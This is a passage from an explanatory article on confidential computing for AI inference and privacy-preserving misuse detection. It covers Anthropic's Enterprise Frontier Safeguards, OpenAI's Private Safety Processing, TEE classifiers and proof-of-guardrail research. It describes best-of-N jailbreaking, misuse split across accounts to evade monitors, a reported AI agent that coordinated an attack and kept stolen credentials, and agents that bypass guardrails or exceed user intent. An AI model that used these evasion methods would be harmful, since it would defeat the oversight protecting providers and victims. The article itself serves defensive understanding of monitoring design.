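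Anthropic doesn't seem to have launched a confidential inference service for customers. It may have used part of the design to protect its weights, which wouldn't require an announcement. In September 2026 it announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the system stores data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, with a phased release starting in the fall. This affects who holds the data after Claude processes it, but doesn't by itself stop a machine's operator from reading a prompt during processing.

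*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 percent chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. This is one outsider's forecast, but most of the parts needed to build one now exist, and Apple has shown that a company can combine them on rented machines.

### Where Opaque's experience would fit

Anthropic has published no plan that connects Opaque with this design. What follows is inference from what Opaque's engineers had built.

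The API server may be the easiest part for Opaque's engineers to move into a TEE. It runs ordinary server software, which changes often and has to handle many requests at once. Anthropic's engineers could presumably do this themselves, but Opaque's had already run such software in TEEs for paying customers with regulated data.

Opaque's platform also let customers check the evidence themselves, which Anthropic's design did not. Opaque's engineers had to decide what to give a customer's security team, how to explain a failed attestation, and how to approve new measurements without interrupting the service. An outside keyserver for Claude would raise all these problems. For example, if Anthropic updated the loader before the hospital had approved the new version on its keyserver, the hospital would lose access to Claude until it approved the update.

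AI agents are the best-supported match, because LeMagIT reported that Anthropic wants to use confidential computing to secure agents' workflows. Anthropic's 2025 post describes a single prompt going to the model and back. An agent that reads the hospital's database, calls an outside service and writes to a billing system sends records to places the loader doesn't protect. Opaque designed Confidential MCP to control and record those calls. If the loader attested to the weights it had loaded, it would also supply the evidence about remote models that TRACE records lack.

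The Berkeley group's work on access patterns might have a narrower use. Unless rewritten, the API server's tokenizer could reveal parts of the prompt through its table lookups, even inside a TEE. But Popa, who led much of this research, doesn't seem to be joining Anthropic.

Opaque's engineers can't add confidential computing to an accelerator that lacks it or stop a cloud company's technician from installing an interposer. Anthropic depends on its chip suppliers and data center owners to address those problems. It ended its 2025 post by asking hardware designers to build the missing features into their chips.

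## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read the data

The hospital wants to keep Anthropic from reading its patients' records. But Anthropic also sells Claude to people it knows little about, and some of them use it for fraud or to break into computers. AI companies have caught such users by having software, and sometimes employees, read their prompts. Hiding every customer's prompts from Anthropic would hide these users' prompts too.

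Some business customers have relied on zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. ZDR protects less than confidential computing, because the provider's machines still handle the text unencrypted. Automated filters still check each request, but nobody at the provider can search past requests for patterns of misuse.

### Why Anthropic began keeping prompts

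On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose a filter stops each variation with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

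1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

A filter that judges every request separately can't notice that the same account has just failed almost 300 times.

Other attackers may never set off the filter. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites a real case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organizations, an AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

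The customer may also be the victim of misuse. Someone who steals the hospital's password for Claude can pass as the hospital, and Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored text by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Many regulated companies still found the rule hard to accept. They have to control who sees privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and if they give their data to another vendor, they may have to notify their own customers and change their contracts with them.

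### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced in September 2026, moves the stored text to the customer. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. If the hospital switched on every option, a request would go through these steps:

1. The hospital sends a prompt, automated filters check it, and Claude answers as usual.
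2. The prompt and answer go into storage in the hospital's own cloud account. The hospital controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.
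4. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The hospital's security staff can collect it from storage or have it sent to their existing monitoring software.
5. The hospital's staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

No one at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the text, Pogorelec reports, and Anthropic doesn't use it to train models or classifiers.

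Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so a company that uses EFS may have only some of these protections. Without fully automated review, Anthropic's reviewers could presumably still read flagged text. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and moving it.

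OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against an account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that early customers were testing the system.

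| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the provider's employees can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | Flagged text, if they are approved reviewers |
| EFS with every option on | In the customer's cloud account | No text |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The alert's category and severity |

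The monitoring software has to read the text to check it for misuse, so the customer's encryption keys don't hide the text from it. The hospital's audit log can show that the software opened a file, but not what it did with the contents. The hospital has to take Anthropic's word for that, or the cloud company's if the cloud company runs the monitoring.

### The public beta and the temporary exemption

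EFS entered public beta in late November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It covers the Claude Platform (Anthropic's own service for developers), including the version on Amazon's cloud, as well as Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. On Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data stays in its environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is due soon. Pogorelec's list for the beta omits Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which were on Anthropic's September list.

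Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR. This exemption covers a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* has since added Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1, eligible Bedrock customers have ZDR only through December 31, 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may read whatever a classifier flags. Amazon wrote this before the beta, when customer-owned storage was still planned, so the terms may change. A hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock would still be wise to set up EFS before January 2027.

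### Letting only a verdict leave the TEE

The provider could detect misuse by running a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, inside the TEE with Claude. The classifier would read the prompt and the answer, and the TEE would send the provider only a verdict, such as "acceptable" or "cyberattack". An expert could confirm from the source code that the monitoring software sends out nothing else, and the hospital could then use attestation to check that the TEE is running that software.

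If there are eight possible verdicts, each one carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, far too few to hold a patient's record. But a dishonest provider could choose what those bits mean. For example, if it trained the classifier to answer "fraud" whenever a record mentions a certain politician, it would learn which requests mention that politician. The hospital therefore needs someone it trusts to test the classifier as well as the program around it. Publishing the classifier would make testing easier, but it would also let attackers practice evading it.

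In its 2025 post on confidential inference, Anthropic raised the related idea that the trusted loader, which decrypts prompts for Claude, might require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model. Anthropic gave no details, but the classifier could sign a hash of each prompt it accepts, and the loader could refuse any prompt without a matching signature. This would prevent an intruder who had taken over the inference server from running Claude without the safeguards.

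The signature alone wouldn't keep prompts private from Anthropic. In the 2025 design, the API server reads every prompt, and the classifier could run there. To hide the prompts, Anthropic would have to move the classifier into a TEE. It would also need a separate check for the answers, because a signature issued before Claude starts answering can cover only the prompt.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

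*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for a different customer problem. A developer offers an AI agent online and says that a guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe or false output, screens everything the agent does. Users can't tell whether this is true, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

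The researchers put an open-source guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program and ran the wrapper in a TEE. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and passes all messages to and from it through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs an attestation that contains the wrapper's measurement and

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the user's message and *r* the response. The user verifies the attestation against the published code and recalculates *d*. If everything matches, that guardrail program ran when the agent produced that response.

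The researchers tested the checks by changing a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a byte of the attestation 100 times, and the response 100 times. The checks caught every change. The researchers also measured the delay with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that depends on Amazon's hypervisor.

| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
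| Check a message with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 29.7% |
| Write a response (same test) | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38.0% |
| Check facts with Loki | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 27.8% |
| Write a response (same test) | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues give the average overhead as 34 percent, which matches the first two rows, but all four rows average 30 percent. Signing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the TEE had to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory.

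These figures are a poor guide to the overhead of private misuse detection, because the language models ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent text to outside services that ran Llama Guard and the agent's model, GPT-5.1, so those services could read it. Jin and colleagues wanted to show that the check had taken place, and assumed that the developer could see the conversation. For the hospital, the classifier would also have to run in a TEE, probably on a GPU in confidential mode.

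The researchers warn that their proof doesn't show that an agent is safe. Llama Guard caught only 54 percent of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and teach the agent to get around it. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting developers add only prompts, not programs, to the wrapper.

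### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a far better classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are misuse. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else would flag 99 cases of misuse and about 10,000 legitimate requests each day.

| | Requests | Flagged |
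|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 99 |
| Legitimate use | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

About 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 100,000. Llama Guard would do much worse than this hypothetical classifier. It wrongly flagged 11 percent of the safe messages in Jin and colleagues' test, a rate that would produce 1.1 million false alarms a day in this example.

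A verdict without the underlying text is enough to block a single answer. Refusing one legitimate request in a thousand is annoying, but the user can rephrase it. Suspending an account or calling the police requires more information. The 10,000 false alarms will include doctors asking about nerve agents and engineers testing their own networks, and the verdict "cyberattack" is the same for an engineer and an attacker. Someone has to read the text or ask the customer first. Reading all the flagged requests, at two minutes each, would take 42 people working eight hours a day.

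The provider could run a slower, more careful classifier on the flagged requests, also inside the TEE. If it caught 99 percent of the misuse it saw and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, about 98 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. That is probably too optimistic, because the two classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If one wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, the other may well do the same. Even with this result, the provider couldn't tell the real cases from the false alarms by the classifiers' verdicts.

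### Misuse spread over many accounts

An attacker can also split a job into requests that don't warrant a flag individually. For example, they might use one account to ask how to scan a network, another to get help with a faulty script, and a third to have Claude summarize a stolen file. To connect these requests, a monitor has to keep track of earlier ones and compare accounts.

Counting verdicts is enough to detect some patterns of misuse. The best-of-N attacker sets off the filter hundreds of times, and the provider can see that without reading the text. Counting doesn't work for the divided job, where every verdict is "acceptable", so the monitor needs the text or detailed notes on it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia making the same point about OpenAI's system, that software can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information.

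A monitor in a TEE could encrypt its records with a key that only the attested program can get, then store them outside the TEE. The operator couldn't read the records but could give the monitor an old copy that lacks recent warnings. The monitor would need a trusted counter or clock to detect this. An attacker could also evade detection by spreading the misuse over a longer period than the records cover.

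Detecting misuse across customers is harder still. If each company's conversations stay in its own storage under its own keys, a monitor that looks at one company at a time will miss a thief who uses credentials stolen from five, because the activity would look only slightly unusual in each company's records. Anthropic says EFS can find patterns across accounts, but did not specify in its announcement whether that includes accounts at different companies. A shared monitor in a TEE could compare the records without showing any company another's data, but every company would first have to approve the same program, and then each new version of it.

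### Who reads the flagged text

One response to the false-alarm problem is to let reviewers read only the flagged conversations. In the example, those would be about 0.1 percent of requests, and the rest would stay sealed. Anthropic's 30-day rule already works roughly like this, but the restriction depends on Anthropic's own access controls. With a TEE, a keyserver could release the key to a conversation only when the attested classifier had flagged it, and the program could cap the number of disclosures per day. The disclosed text would still come mostly from innocent people, and it would be unusually sensitive, because classifiers flag questions about poisons, crimes and security flaws. Even one such disclosure may be unacceptable to a law firm or a hospital.

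EFS leaves the reading to the customer. The hospital's own staff may already have permission to see the records, and they can find out whether a colleague was testing the network that day. In the example, a company that sends 100,000 requests a day would get about 100 false alarms and one real case. A large bank has a team to investigate these, but a small clinic may not. Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it.

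Customer review works best when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials or an agent that ignores its instructions. A signed record of the agent's tool calls, such as a TRACE record, could help the staff reconstruct what happened. But if the customer is the criminal, a report sent only to the customer alerts the criminal and nobody else. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also learns the category and severity and can close the account. Anthropic reduces the risk by limiting EFS to eligible organizations, though an eligible company can still have a dishonest security chief.

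A third possibility is for software inside the TEE to write a summary that leaves out names and quotations. Safety Cases already omit the prompts and answers. A summary might report that one account tried to enter 40 networks in three days, from which a reviewer would learn much more than from the label "cyberattack". But details that help a reviewer judge a case can also identify someone, as "a patient with a rare disease at a small hospital" could even without a name. The software could instead report only patterns shared by many accounts, which would help the provider follow trends but not judge an individual account.

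Any of these systems will sometimes punish an innocent customer. If the provider can't read the conversation, the customer has to disclose it to appeal. In the abstract of the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Tetali's main argument, though, is that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without people routinely reading the text.

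### Opaque's technology and these safeguards

Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor Pogorelec's report on the beta mentions Opaque or TEEs. Any connection is therefore speculation.

The technology would fit, though, since Opaque's platform already ran prompt filters inside TEEs. EFS customers can hold the keys to their stored conversations. If Anthropic ran the monitoring software in a TEE, the hospital's keyserver could release those keys only to a version the hospital had approved.
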